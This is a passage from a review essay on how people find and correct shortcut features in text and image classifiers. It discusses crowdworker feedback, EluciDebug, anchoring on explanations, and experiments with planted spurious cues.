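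The annotator again did better by switching off all 18 features that involved gender words. This reduced the gap to 0.205, but the F-score fell by four points to 0.743. In their later survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite gender bias in abusive-language detection as a fault that the method handles well. The annotator's corrections largely support this claim, but the crowdworkers' corrections are evidence against it.

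The newsgroup result complements the earlier experiment because Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed headers and footers before training. This eliminated "Posting" and "Host", but workers still found enough other shortcuts to improve the F-score on the outside web pages by almost seven points. Many of these shortcuts were names, including "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider". Names are less conspicuous than header lines, but they still look out of place in an explanation for the atheism class.

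The clothing reviews had no such obvious faults. One feature that the workers rejected responded to "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". Parents often wrote this in favourable reviews of clothes, but it is no reason to expect a favourable review of an album. The workers were right to reject it, and the networks improved by 0.6 points on music reviews and 0.4 points on a mixture of products. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues say the gains were small because most of the features were already relevant. The workers may instead have missed subtler shortcuts, and without a list of the true ones there is no way to tell the two explanations apart.

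The method becomes expensive with larger networks because it collects ten answers for each feature. Thirty features require 300 answers. The basic version of BERT, a widely used language model, has 768 features in the corresponding layer, so it would require 7,680.

### When pooling votes helps

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni advise developers to rely on collective rather than individual feedback. Whether this helps depends on why people make mistakes. Suppose ten workers choose between two answers, independently of one another, and each is right with probability *p*. The probability that at least six are right is

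$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

If each of ten workers is right 70% of the time, at least six are right in about 85% of cases. They split five to five in 10%, and the majority is wrong in 5%. But if a shared misconception reduces each worker's chance of being right to 40%, at least six are right in about 17% of cases. The gap between 85% and 17% widens with more workers.

| Number of workers | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
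|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 10 | 85% | 17% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Pooling crowdworkers' answers removes random errors, such as hasty clicks, but makes errors that workers share more likely to appear in the combined answer. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021), a paper on instructions for crowdworkers, warns that pooling can amplify a bias that workers share.

A real task mixes questions that most workers get right with questions that mislead most of them. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the misleading fifth. A single worker is then right 64% of the time, and a majority of ten is right 71% of the time. Adding more workers cannot raise the majority's accuracy much above 80%, because a large crowd gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the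 majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The same paper estimates how many independent voters a group is worth when the members' answers are correlated. For *n* voters with correlation *γ*, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

Ten workers are worth about five independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and fewer than three if the correlation is 0.3. Neither group of researchers reported this correlation for their workers.

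A large majority does not guarantee a correct answer either. If the misconception were stronger, and only 10% of workers were right on the misleading fifth of the questions, ten workers would be unanimous on about 9% of all questions and wrong in three quarters of those cases. These numbers are invented, and a unanimous crowd is surely right on words like "Posting". But unanimity alone does not show whether workers are right or share a misconception. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from annotators that include language models, tracks two possible explanations for agreement, a correct label and a shared bias, as new judgements come in.

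In the abusive-language task, asking more people would probably not have helped, because the question left out what the researchers needed to know. The workers who called "these girls are terrible" abusive gave a good answer to the question they were asked. The annotator did better because they had a different instruction.

Researchers could also treat crowdworkers' answers as suggestions and test them before retraining, much as *UNMASK* (2026) tests suggestions from a language model. The language model proposes patterns that recur in the training texts but should not matter for the task, and writes each one as a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text. A later step edits texts to check whether the classifier depends on the pattern. A similar check on crowdworkers' suggestions would catch words that the classifier doesn't use, but someone would still have to decide whether it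 should use the others.

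## Laboratory experiments on adjusting word weights and on the pull of the explanation

The crowdworkers who struck out words never saw the resulting classifier. The group at Oregon State later built EluciDebug, which let people correct a text classifier and watch its predictions change. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, compared it with a version that accepted only label feedback. The results favour word-level feedback, with qualifications. Other experiments give reasons for caution, because a correction that is right for one text can be wrong for others, and people who have seen an explanation may repeat part of it as their own opinion.

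### How a dragged bar becomes a weight

EluciDebug looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. When a user selects a message, a word cloud shows which words count towards which folder, with larger type for stronger evidence. A chart below it compares the number of messages in the folders, because naive Bayes is more likely to choose the fuller one. Another panel lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar per folder. The user can drag the bars, remove words or add new ones.

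Kulesza and colleagues based the design on principles they drew from earlier studies. An explanation should describe the classifier accurately and leave out nothing important, without overwhelming people. People should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself, undo them, and see even their small effects, and the program should never ignore a correction. A classifier that uses thousands of words is hard to explain fully without overwhelming people, so the researchers started theirs with only the ten most informative words, because 50 had done no better in their tests.

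As people had requested in the 2011 email study, EluciDebug shows how many messages contain a word as soon as the user types it. It also puts a grey background behind any message whose predicted folder has just changed.

To turn a dragged bar into a weight, EluciDebug uses a part of naive Bayes that normally has a minor role. The classifier estimates how likely a word *w* is in a folder *c* as

$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{p_{wc}+F_{wc}}{\sum_v p_{vc}+\sum_v F_{vc}}$$

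Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages, and *p* is the number of imaginary occurrences added to that count. The sums run over all the words *v* that the classifier uses. Normally *p* is 1, which only ensures that a word missing from a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. When a user drags a bar upwards, the program increases *p*.

Suppose the classifier's ten words occur 100 times in total in each folder, and "goalie" occurs four times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder. The word's probability is then 5/110 for hockey and 2/110 for baseball, a ratio of 2.5. If a user drags the hockey bar to raise *p* to 20, the probability for hockey rises to 24/129, or about 19%, and the ratio rises to about 10.

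If the hockey folder later grew tenfold, 20 imaginary occurrences would matter much less, and the probability would drop to about 6%. EluciDebug prevents this by increasing *p* in proportion, here to 200. A correction, even a mistaken one, therefore keeps its strength however many messages the user adds, unless the user reverses it.

### Thirty minutes with EluciDebug

The experiment had 77 participants from the university and the local community, none with more than an introductory course in programming. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used the version without explanations or word-level feedback. The classifier distinguished posts in a hockey newsgroup from posts in a baseball newsgroup. It started with five sorted messages per topic, and another 1,185 were unsorted. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

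| Average per participant | EluciDebug | Label feedback only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | None |
| F-score of the classifier they worked on | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F-score with all words, trained on their labels alone | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

EluciDebug users ended with better classifiers, and each of their actions improved the F-score about twice as much as the other group's (0.34 points, compared with 0.16). Their classifiers improved quickly within the first ten actions, and the other group was never ahead after the same number of actions, up to 100. But giving a label is quick, and the other group performed about 180 actions in the half hour, compared with about 108 for EluciDebug users, so the advantage per minute was less than twofold.

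The comparison reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on the participants' labels alone, using every word in the labelled messages. The label-only group's classifiers reached 0.94. Classifiers trained on the EluciDebug users' labels also did slightly better with all the words (0.87) than with the words and weights those users had chosen (0.85). Much of the benefit of word-level feedback may therefore have been to make up for a very small vocabulary, which the researchers had chosen so that they could explain the classifier completely. Kulesza and colleagues also suspect that the word tools drew people away from labelling. Three EluciDebug users labelled nothing, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56 messages.

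EluciDebug users scored 52% higher on the understanding test, which covered a new classifier for messages on swimming and tennis. Participants predicted how it would sort 12 short messages and explained why, and the researcher scored only the reasons. Most of the difference came from words unrelated to either sport that had occurred in the training messages. On these, EluciDebug users averaged 6.8 points out of 8 and the others 2.8. However, only EluciDebug users had a panel listing the new classifier's words during the test, which may explain part of their higher scores.

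Hardly anyone understood the effect of folder size, which had already caused problems in the 2011 study. EluciDebug has a chart to explain this effect, but its users averaged 1.8 points out of 8 on questions about the effect, compared with 0.6 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance.

EluciDebug did not seem to increase workload. The researchers found no difference between the groups on a standard questionnaire, and EluciDebug users rated their program slightly more helpful (4.8 out of 6, compared with 4.3). However, one user of the label-only version commented, "That was a long 30 minutes," so that version may also have been tiring.

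The experiment did not measure how many real shortcuts people removed. On average, EluciDebug users deleted 7.4 of the classifier's ten original words. They may well have been right to do so, since a classifier trained on only ten messages will pick up accidental patterns.

### A fix that helps two reviews and harms five

In *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification*, Qu, Arguello and Wang give an example of a useful word that looks wrong. The word "problems" predicts a favourable product review, probably because satisfied customers write "no problems".

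Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review and predicts praise when the total is above zero. It gives "problems" a weight of +1, and the word appears in seven of the 100 test reviews.

| Reviews | Total of the other words | Total with "problems" | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complaints, such as "Problems since the first week" | −0.6 | +0.4 (wrong) | −0.6 (right) |
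| Five favourable reviews, such as "No problems so far" | −0.3 | +0.7 (right) | −0.3 (wrong) |

A user looking at one of the complaints sees "problems" counted as praise and removes the word. The classifier now gets that complaint right, so the user has good reason to be satisfied. The change also corrects the other complaint, but it makes the classifier get the five favourable reviews wrong. If the classifier had been right on 85 of the 100 reviews, it is now right on 82. The user would notice the drop only by looking at reviews that had seemed to need no attention.

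Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied decisions of this kind, which people make without all the relevant information. In their first experiment, 100 crowdworkers each judged whether 56 words were relevant to the tone of a film review. For every word, they saw ten snippets from reviews and two scores, presented as a classifier's performance with and without the word. The researchers had invented the scores so that they often contradicted the word's meaning. For "amazing", for instance, the scores were 52 with the word and 94 without it.

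The workers paid some attention to the scores, but a word's emotional strength affected their answers about three times as much. They took longer to answer when the two conflicted. The experiment used no real classifier, so it shows how lay users choose words but not how their choices would affect a classifier.

For that, Wu and colleagues studied 25 students and researchers who knew machine learning. Each worked on a real classifier trained on 400 film reviews. It used about 6,460 words and phrases, and participants decided whether to keep or remove each of the 56 most informative words. The program retrained the classifier after every removal. This time the scores on the screen were real and came from 100 other reviews. The researchers reserved 2,500 more for a final test.

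The participants removed 28 words on average. The F-score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used to calculate the displayed scores, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the final test. Wu and colleagues did not find the fall statistically significant, so the result is best interpreted as showing no benefit. Their figures are a little puzzling, because an average fall of 0.011 among 25 people, with the reported standard deviation of 0.019, would normally be significant.

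The displayed scores were probably a poor guide to which words to remove. On average, they differed by between four and five points depending on whether a single word stayed in the classifier. One word among thousands can rarely matter that much, and with only 100 reviews, a handful of changed predictions is enough to produce such a difference, so a person who followed the scores would often have been following chance. The participants seem to have largely ignored them. The scores favoured removing about 26 of the 56 words, and the participants removed 14 of those, compared with the roughly 13 expected if they had chosen without regard to the scores.

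The two groups weighed a word's emotional strength against its score in almost the same way, although the crowdworkers differed more from one another. Lay users would therefore probably not have improved the classifiers either, but the researchers did not test this.

The researchers ran 97,200 simulations with three learning algorithms on film reviews, tweets and emails. Some simulated users chose words by emotional strength, some by the displayed score, and some by a mixture like that of the human participants. None of these rules improved the classifiers on average. The amount of data mattered more. The changes helped slightly with 500 texts for training and checking, made no clear difference with 1,000, and made the classifiers worse with 5,000.

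The effect of data size could explain much of the apparent conflict with the EluciDebug experiment. A classifier trained on only ten messages may have no data on the word "goalie", so a person who adds it provides new information. After thousands of messages, the classifier has a good estimate of the word's usefulness, and the person's guess is more likely to make that estimate worse. EluciDebug users could also add words and label messages, while participants in the film-review experiment could only keep or remove words the program picked.

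Wu and colleagues also criticize EluciDebug for having no separate set of texts for checking progress. Without one, users may fit their corrections to the test data and never notice that the classifier will do worse on other texts.

Their own experiment has a different weakness as a guide to debugging, because they tested only on familiar data. A person who removed real shortcuts from the film-review classifier could have seemed to achieve nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues' hand-cleaning had even lowered accuracy on familiar posts. The experiment is good evidence that choosing words one at a time is a poor way to raise ordinary test scores, but it doesn't show much about whether people can repair a classifier that depends on shortcuts.

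### Who follows a wrong explanation

Anchoring is a separate problem. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) examined whether it depends on how much a person knows in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*. Crowdworkers judged whether each person in a set of census records earned more than $80,000 a year, based on entries such as age, occupation and marital status rather than on text.

In active learning, a program selects the cases it classifies with the least confidence for a person to label, and learns from each label. Ghai and colleagues divided 36 crowdworkers into three groups of 12. One group saw only the record, another also saw the program's prediction, and the third saw both plus a bar chart of the five entries that had influenced the prediction most. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a classifier that had barely begun to learn and 20 for one that had learned from 200 labels. The researchers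 varied which classifier came first to control for order effects.

The crowdworkers first practised on 20 cases and learned the right answers, and the researchers used their practice scores to measure task knowledge. Seeing the explanation, rather than the prediction alone, helped people with high practice scores label more accurately but made people with low scores less accurate. The low scorers became more likely to agree with the program when it was wrong. The researchers had expected explanations to help the low scorers most.

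This evidence is tentative, because only 12 people saw explanations and the result for mistaken agreement was at the edge of statistical significance. The anchoring also did not measurably harm the classifiers, which ended up about equally accurate in all three groups. The classifiers learned only from the labels, not from the crowdworkers' comments on the explanations.

The third group wrote 258 comments, of which 45% were no use to a developer, for example because they only expressed agreement. In another 81, participants asked for an entry to count more or less, and in 28 they asked to add an entry, remove one or reverse its effect. Only ten comments were about combinations of entries, for example that working hours matter less in farming.

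The chart showed five entries, but the typical comment mentioned only one, usually one that had surprised the writer. One common complaint was "Too much weight put into being married". People who saw no explanation wrote mostly about occupation, so the chart broadened the range of criticisms. But people who comment mainly on surprises may overlook a shortcut that looks normal, such as "Reuters".

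People were vague about how much a feature's weight should change. They wrote that marital status should count "somewhat less" or that age should be "more negatively ranked", and some repeated the same request case after case. Ghai and colleagues doubt that lay users can state an accurate number. They recommend showing the effect of each rough correction quickly, so that people can adjust it step by step. EluciDebug works this way, but people also make the errors that Wu and colleagues describe when they adjust step by step. Showing the effect quickly therefore helps only if people can see how a correction changes other cases as well as the one on the screen.

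Explanations may also have made the work harder. On a five-point scale, average workload was a little over 2 in the group that saw only the records and about 3 in the group that also saw explanations. The increase was statistically clear only among people who already knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully. Explanations also reduced satisfaction among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. By contrast, EluciDebug users, who could act on the explanations they read, reported no extra workload.

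Explanations had one clear benefit, in that they lowered people's trust in the barely trained classifier and raised it in the better one.

People may be less prone to this kind of anchoring when they work with text. Most people know what "goalie" means, but few know how strongly marriage predicts income, so more people know enough to resist a bad explanation of a text. Smith-Renner and colleagues compared the words that people chose with and without an explanation, and an experiment with product reviews measured how strong the explanation's pull was.

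### Counting the same evidence twice

The update can go wrong even if the explanation misleads nobody. Suppose a classifier has found in its training data that "disappointed" goes with low ratings. It shows this to a user, who agrees that the word matters. If the classifier treats the answer as independent evidence, it becomes more certain. But the user may have agreed only because of the pattern on the screen, in which case the classifier has counted the same training data twice. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data and propose a way to correct it.

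Their method assumes that the user reasons sensibly, starting from the probability on the screen and adjusting it in the light of what they know. The program can then work backwards to find what the user added. If the machine shows a probability *m* that a word is relevant and the user answers *u*, the strength of the user's own evidence is

$$\frac{u/(1-u)}{m/(1-m)}$$

The fraction divides the odds after the user has considered the word by the odds the machine displayed. A result of 1 means the user has added nothing.

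For example, suppose the machine shows 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the user answers 0.90, which is 9 to 1. A program that treats the answer as independent evidence multiplies the two and gets odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. With the correction, the user's own evidence is worth 9/4. Multiplying the machine's odds by this gives 9 to 1, which is the user's 0.90. If the user had simply confirmed 0.80, the first program would have moved to 0.94, and the corrected one would have stayed at 0.80.

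Daee and colleagues tested the correction with 48 university students and researchers, some of whom may have known machine learning. They excluded three who skipped most of the questions or rushed. The program predicted the star ratings of kitchen products from reviews, with 500 for training and 4,649 for testing. Participants moved sliders to say how likely each of 70 words and phrases was to be relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the program's estimates for 22.

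| Version | Mean squared error on the test reviews |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback from sliders that started at zero | 1.749 |
| Feedback from sliders that started at the machine's estimates | 1.744 |
| The same feedback after the correction | 1.705 |

Feedback reduced the error in both groups, and the correction reduced it further for all 22 people it applied to. The practical gains are small. The square root of the error, roughly the size of a typical mistake, fell from 1.35 stars without feedback to 1.31 with corrected feedback.

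The machine's estimates seem to have influenced people's answers. The correlation between the two was 0.46 when people saw the estimates and 0.33 when they did not. The 0.33 serves as a baseline, since people and machines will agree to some extent because both are often right. For example, the machine gave "recommend" a probability of only 0.16. People who saw this answered 0.74 on average, and people who did not see it answered 0.84. Daee and colleagues list the ten words on which the groups differed most clearly, and in every case the answers of those who saw the estimates were shifted toward the machine's. However, sliders that start at zero may also influence answers, so the experiment compares two starting points and has no group without one.

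EluciDebug could count evidence twice in the same way. A black line on each bar marks the classifier's estimate, and users drag the bar from there. If someone raises a bar because it already looks high, the program adds imaginary occurrences of the word to the real ones that made the bar high.

The correction assumes that the machine's estimate influences the user's. If a user arrived at 0.90 without looking at the machine's 0.80, the two estimates are separate pieces of evidence. The right answer would then be 0.97, and the corrected program's estimate would be too low. Ten of the 22 participants said they had not considered the machine's estimates much, yet the correction improved the predictions for them too. They may have been influenced without realising it.

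A simpler explanation for some of the improvement may be that the corrected update lets users overrule the machine on words like "recommend", where the machine was probably wrong. For any single word, the corrected update always ends at the probability the user gave. If a user answers 0.74 for "recommend", the result is 0.74, while the uncorrected update would combine that answer with the machine's 0.16 to give about 0.35.

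## Tests in which the real shortcuts are known

To score people's corrections directly, researchers need a list of right answers. In an early text experiment, 58% of the words people thought relevant were on such a list, and people found 65% of the words on it. But the researchers had built the list from the words that best predicted the category, so it could have included shortcuts, which can predict a category very well. Experiments with pictures come closer to showing how often people spot a real shortcut, because the researchers put the shortcut in themselves. Nearly everyone found it in one experiment, but in another no explanation helped people who did not already know what to look for.

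### Matching a list of informative words

In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) had two or three people judge words and short phrases for each of five classification tasks. The participants saw each word or phrase without context and said whether it was likely to help distinguish the category. On average, they rated their own knowledge of the topics at 2.4 out of 5.

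The researchers compared the answers with the 20 words or phrases that had the highest information gain, which measures how much a word reduces uncertainty about the category:

$$IG(w)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid w)$$

Here *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the category *Y* before checking whether the word *w* is in the text, and *H(Y | w)* is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With two equally common categories, the gain ranges from 0 for a word that gives no information about the category to 1 bit for a word whose presence or absence determines it. Raghavan and colleagues calculated the gain from all the labelled texts, far more than any participant saw. Researchers call such a source of near-perfect answers an oracle.

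| Task | Precision | Recall | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 42% | 70% | 0.50 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 54% | 81% | 0.74 |
| Company earnings | 53% | 66% | 0.50 |
| Middle East politics | 68% | 55% | 0.80 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 72% | 56% | 0.86 |
| Average | 58% | 65% | 0.68 |

People chose good words rather than striking out bad ones, so precision here is the share of their chosen words that were on the list, and recall is the share of the list that they chose. A typical participant found about 13 of the 20 words and chose about nine others. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

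This is a fairly good result for people with little knowledge of the topics. A classifier trained on 50 labelled texts did much worse at picking out the same words, with a precision of 35% and a recall of 38%. People also took less than three seconds to judge a word, compared with 14 to label a text.

One participant could not reliably tell news about earnings from news about company takeovers, but still found 14 of the 20 words for earnings and chose only five others. Hartmann and Sonntag warn that people who label texts correctly may explain the labels badly, and this participant shows that the reverse is possible too. Another participant missed "ct" because they did not learn that it stood for "cents" until they read the articles later. Showing the words in context would probably have prevented that mistake.

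Raghavan and colleagues then simulated training that combined these word choices with labelled texts. They expected the choices to be imperfect, so they multiplied the counts of the chosen words by ten instead of deleting the others. With 22 labelled texts, this improved the F-score on all five tasks. For example, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on the baseball and hockey task and from 0.08 to 0.58 on the Hurricane Mitch task.

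In a 2013 experiment, Das, Moore and Wong let people choose words more freely. Their 43 participants, mostly students, had no background in computer science or machine learning. Each got 24 newsgroup posts about computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space, and had 12 minutes to highlight anything that might help a program recognise the topic. On average, they chose about eight items per topic. About 40% of these were not in the program's vocabulary, including phrases, punctuation and combinations of separate words.

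The participants' words had an average information gain of 0.035, compared with 0.078 for the oracle's. Ten of the 43 participants chose "sale", the oracle's top word, but nobody chose "writes", its top word for medicine. Das and colleagues used a database of common-sense knowledge to measure how closely each word was related to its topic. The participants' words were more closely related than the oracle's, but relatedness explained only 4% of the variation in information gain. Like the students in the email studies, the participants seem to have chosen words by meaning, which is a weak guide to how well a word predicts the category.

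### Why a mismatch can be to a person's credit

In newsgroup posts, "writes" usually introduces a quotation from an earlier message. It was presumably informative because people in the medicine group quoted one another more often than sellers did. The word has nothing to do with medicine and would be unlikely to appear in a medical leaflet. For the purpose of debugging, the 43 people who ignored it were right, unlike the oracle.

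The same would happen with "Posting". If the two groups in Ribeiro and colleagues' training posts were equally large, its information gain would be about 0.25 bits. A genuinely relevant word that occurred in 10% of the posts, with 90% of those from the atheism group, would have a gain of only about 0.06 bits. "Posting" would therefore rank far above it, and a person who correctly rejected "Posting" would get a lower recall score.

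Scoring answers against the list can also count mistakes as correct. In the collection of real and fake news, the name Reuters would have an information gain of about 0.96 bits if both kinds of article were equally common, so anyone who chose it as a good word would be marked correct.

Suppose five of the 20 words on a list are shortcuts. A person who chose the 15 good words and rejected every shortcut would have a recall of 75%, while someone who chose all 20 would reach 100%. Raghavan and colleagues' participants missed about seven of the 20 words on average, but the scores don't show how many of the seven were shortcuts. The 65% recall therefore measures how well people can guess which words a statistical procedure would choose. It may understate or overstate how well they can tell good words from shortcuts.

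In the 2013 experiment, the participants' words improved all the classifiers, but the oracle's words improved them more, with differences of up to about ten points in F-score. The test posts came from the same newsgroups as the training posts, so words like "writes" were still useful. Some of the oracle's lead may therefore have come from shortcuts that would fail on posts from elsewhere.

A reference based on a person's reading avoids this problem. In *XCrowd*, Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024) asked crowdworkers how two people, places or organisations in a sentence were related, for example whether two people were siblings. The workers then highlighted the words that had led them to their answer. On a random sample of 85 tasks, the researchers compared the majority's highlights with a hired expert's. Precision was 86% and recall 88% on one dataset, and 94% and 92% on the other.

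These workers were a select group who had passed a language test, ranked in the top 10% on the platform and completed training. They also had to keep their accuracy above 60% on questions with known answers. Their task was easier than debugging. Someone who reads that a man died "after a long hunger strike" can point to the words that give the cause of death, but to decide whether a classifier should use some other word in the sentence, they have to guess about sentences they haven't seen.

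A program can still use the highlights to find shortcuts, by subtracting them from an explanation. SpanBERT, one of the language models in the study, sometimes recognised a statement about a cause of death partly from a date and a place. Such statements often mention both, but neither is a reason to think the sentence gives a cause of death. On the first dataset, the workers had highlighted 78% of the words that LIME showed as important to SpanBERT when the model was right, but only 44% when it was wrong.

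With this method, people only highlight what matters in a text, and a program searches for faults. It will also produce false alarms, because people differ in how much they highlight. On the first dataset, Smirnova and colleagues' three workers all highlighted 56% of the words that at least one of them highlighted. Some marked a single word where others marked the whole phrase, so a word that nobody highlighted may still be harmless.

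### A program that never misses

Simulated users avoid these differences between people. Teso and Kersting (2019) used one in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* to test CAIPI, a method that turns corrections into new training data. CAIPI picks a text that the classifier labels with low confidence and shows the user the predicted label with a LIME explanation. If the label is wrong, the user only supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation contains irrelevant words, the user marks those words.

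In its basic form, CAIPI then makes several copies of the text for each marked word. It changes or replaces that word in the copies but keeps the label, so the classifier learns that the label does not depend on the word. If a user marks four words and CAIPI makes three copies for each, it adds 12 texts to the training data. If one of the four marks is a mistake, three of those texts teach the classifier to ignore a useful word.

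For their text experiment, Teso and Kersting used a variant of this step on posts from the atheism and Christianity newsgroups, with headers and footers removed. A statistical feature selection procedure selected about a fifth of the vocabulary as relevant. If a post contained six relevant words, LIME showed the six words that most influenced the classifier, and the simulated user marked any that were not among the relevant words. The classifier's explanations matched the relevant words better with these corrections than without them.

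The result shows that corrections can push a classifier towards a list, but not that the list was right, because Teso and Kersting used the same list to make the corrections and to score the explanations. Removing the headers would not have removed every shortcut, since names such as "Keith" remain in the posts. A statistical procedure could easily classify "keith" as relevant, and the simulated user would then accept it in every post, whereas a human reader would strike it out.

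In other ways the program is far better than a person. It checks every word in every explanation, while the typical comment in Ghai and colleagues' experiment mentioned only one of the five entries on the chart. It has the full list of words, whereas people found 65% of the words on Raghavan and colleagues' lists. It always judges a word the same way, whatever the explanation shows, whereas people's answers in Daee and colleagues' experiment moved towards the machine's estimates when they could see those estimates.

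If a person had a 65% chance of catching each irrelevant word, independently of the others, they would catch all four in an explanation only about 18% of the time. Teso and Kersting's program catches all of them every time. In a footnote, Teso and Kersting acknowledge that corrections from non-experts may be incomplete or noisy, and suggest giving the added training data less weight.

Simulation is still a sensible way to test an update, because it shows what the update could achieve with perfect feedback. In a set of clothing pictures, the shade of a small patch in one corner indicated the type of clothing during training but was random in the test. The researchers knew where the patches were, so nobody had to find them. A neural network classified only 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded patch raised accuracy to 82%, and adding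 five copies raised it to 86%.

Before their work with crowdworkers, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simulation in which they added ten artificial features to book and DVD reviews as shortcuts. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other during training, but equally common in both during testing. A program then used explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. It treated every artificial feature shown in an explanation as untrustworthy, so its recall for the displayed shortcuts was 100% by design. The same test with human readers would have directly measured how often people spot a shortcut, provided that the planted words looked like ordinary ones.

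Researchers still simulate human judgements in this way. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) did so for explanations of predictions from tables of data, using fixed lists of relevant and irrelevant features. They drew up the lists for two medical datasets from clinical guidelines. Guidelines are a better basis than statistics because they are unlikely to recommend a shortcut, but the simulated person still applies them without error. The researchers also collected human judgements of 1,050 explanations, with five people judging each.

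### Shortcuts hidden in pictures

In the best-known test with a known shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training pictures so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to recognise snow, as they intended. They then showed 27 people its predictions for ten other pictures. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

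The researchers asked people whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same pictures with explanations, which left visible only the parts that had most influenced the classifier's predictions, and asked again.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
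| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

A recall of 93% is impressive, but all 27 participants were graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, so they had probably heard of this kind of fault. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. The experiment also did not include a sound classifier, so it does not show how often people would see a shortcut where there was none.

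Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did include a properly working classifier in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). They asked 54 people with varying knowledge of machine learning to act as quality testers at a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. One version of the software relied on the background. Participants saw pictures, predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that influenced the prediction. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the software for sale.

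With two kinds of heat map, the median rating was 4 for the sound classifier and 2 for the one that relied on the background. With the third kind, both medians were 3. Most people who saw the faulty classifier said the heat map did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

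In a later experiment, reported in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) told one group of participants about possible shortcuts beforehand and left the other to find them. The shortcuts were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before, so this was not a purely lay group either.

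The researchers also confirmed that the faulty classifiers used the shortcuts. They took pictures that a classifier did not assign to a class, added the shortcut for that class, and counted how many predictions switched to that class. They considered the classifier faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. The same check would work for text. One could add "posting" to 100 posts that a classifier had assigned to Christianity and count how many switched to atheism.

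None of the three kinds of explanation helped people who had not been told about the shortcut. Among people who had been told, only one kind helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. This kind measured how strongly the classifier relied on a concept that the researchers had named in advance, such as stripes, so it can help people check for a shortcut they already suspect but not find one they don't.

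In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) got better results from 26 non-experts with a different display. Instead of explanations, participants saw pictures from one class, with those the classifier got right on the left and its mistakes on the right. They completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___". The program showed a score for how well their phrase separated the mistakes from the other pictures, and they could try again.

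One task was to tell land birds from water birds, and the classifier relied partly on whether the background was land or water. The paper lists 25 phrases that each earned a participant's highest on-screen score. Of these, 18 named something in the background, most often trees, forest or water. The other seven included "ducks", "wings" and "motion blur". If each phrase counts as one person's answer, 72% found the shortcut. This is the closest these experiments come to a recall figure for lay people, but it covers only their best attempts, which were guided by the score.

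In the other task, the classifier had to recognise blond hair and relied partly on gender. Only ten of the 19 best phrases on the list named gender. Most of the rest described hair colour, such as "darker blonde", and would count as misses in a test that accepted only gender. But the classifier also made consistent mistakes on bleached and darker blond hair, and the researchers had not known this. People can therefore be right about a fault other than the one researchers know for certain.

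The phrases also helped to repair the classifiers. Lee and colleagues used each phrase to divide the training pictures into two groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on whichever group was harder. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy averaged about 70%, compared with 49% to 63% for ordinary training. Retraining with a description by one of the researchers gave 76%. The 70% slightly overstates the participants' success, because it averages the results from whichever of each person's phrases worked best. Accuracy over all the bird pictures fell from about 95% to 84%.

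### Why some shortcuts are easy and others go unseen

A person can only find a shortcut that appears in the items they look at. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the newsgroup posts, so someone who reads ten random posts has a 92% chance of seeing it. For a shortcut that occurs in 2% of posts, the chance is 18%. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar limit with pictures. When a picture did not contain the shortcut, the explanations from the faulty and normal classifiers were too similar to reveal the fault reliably.

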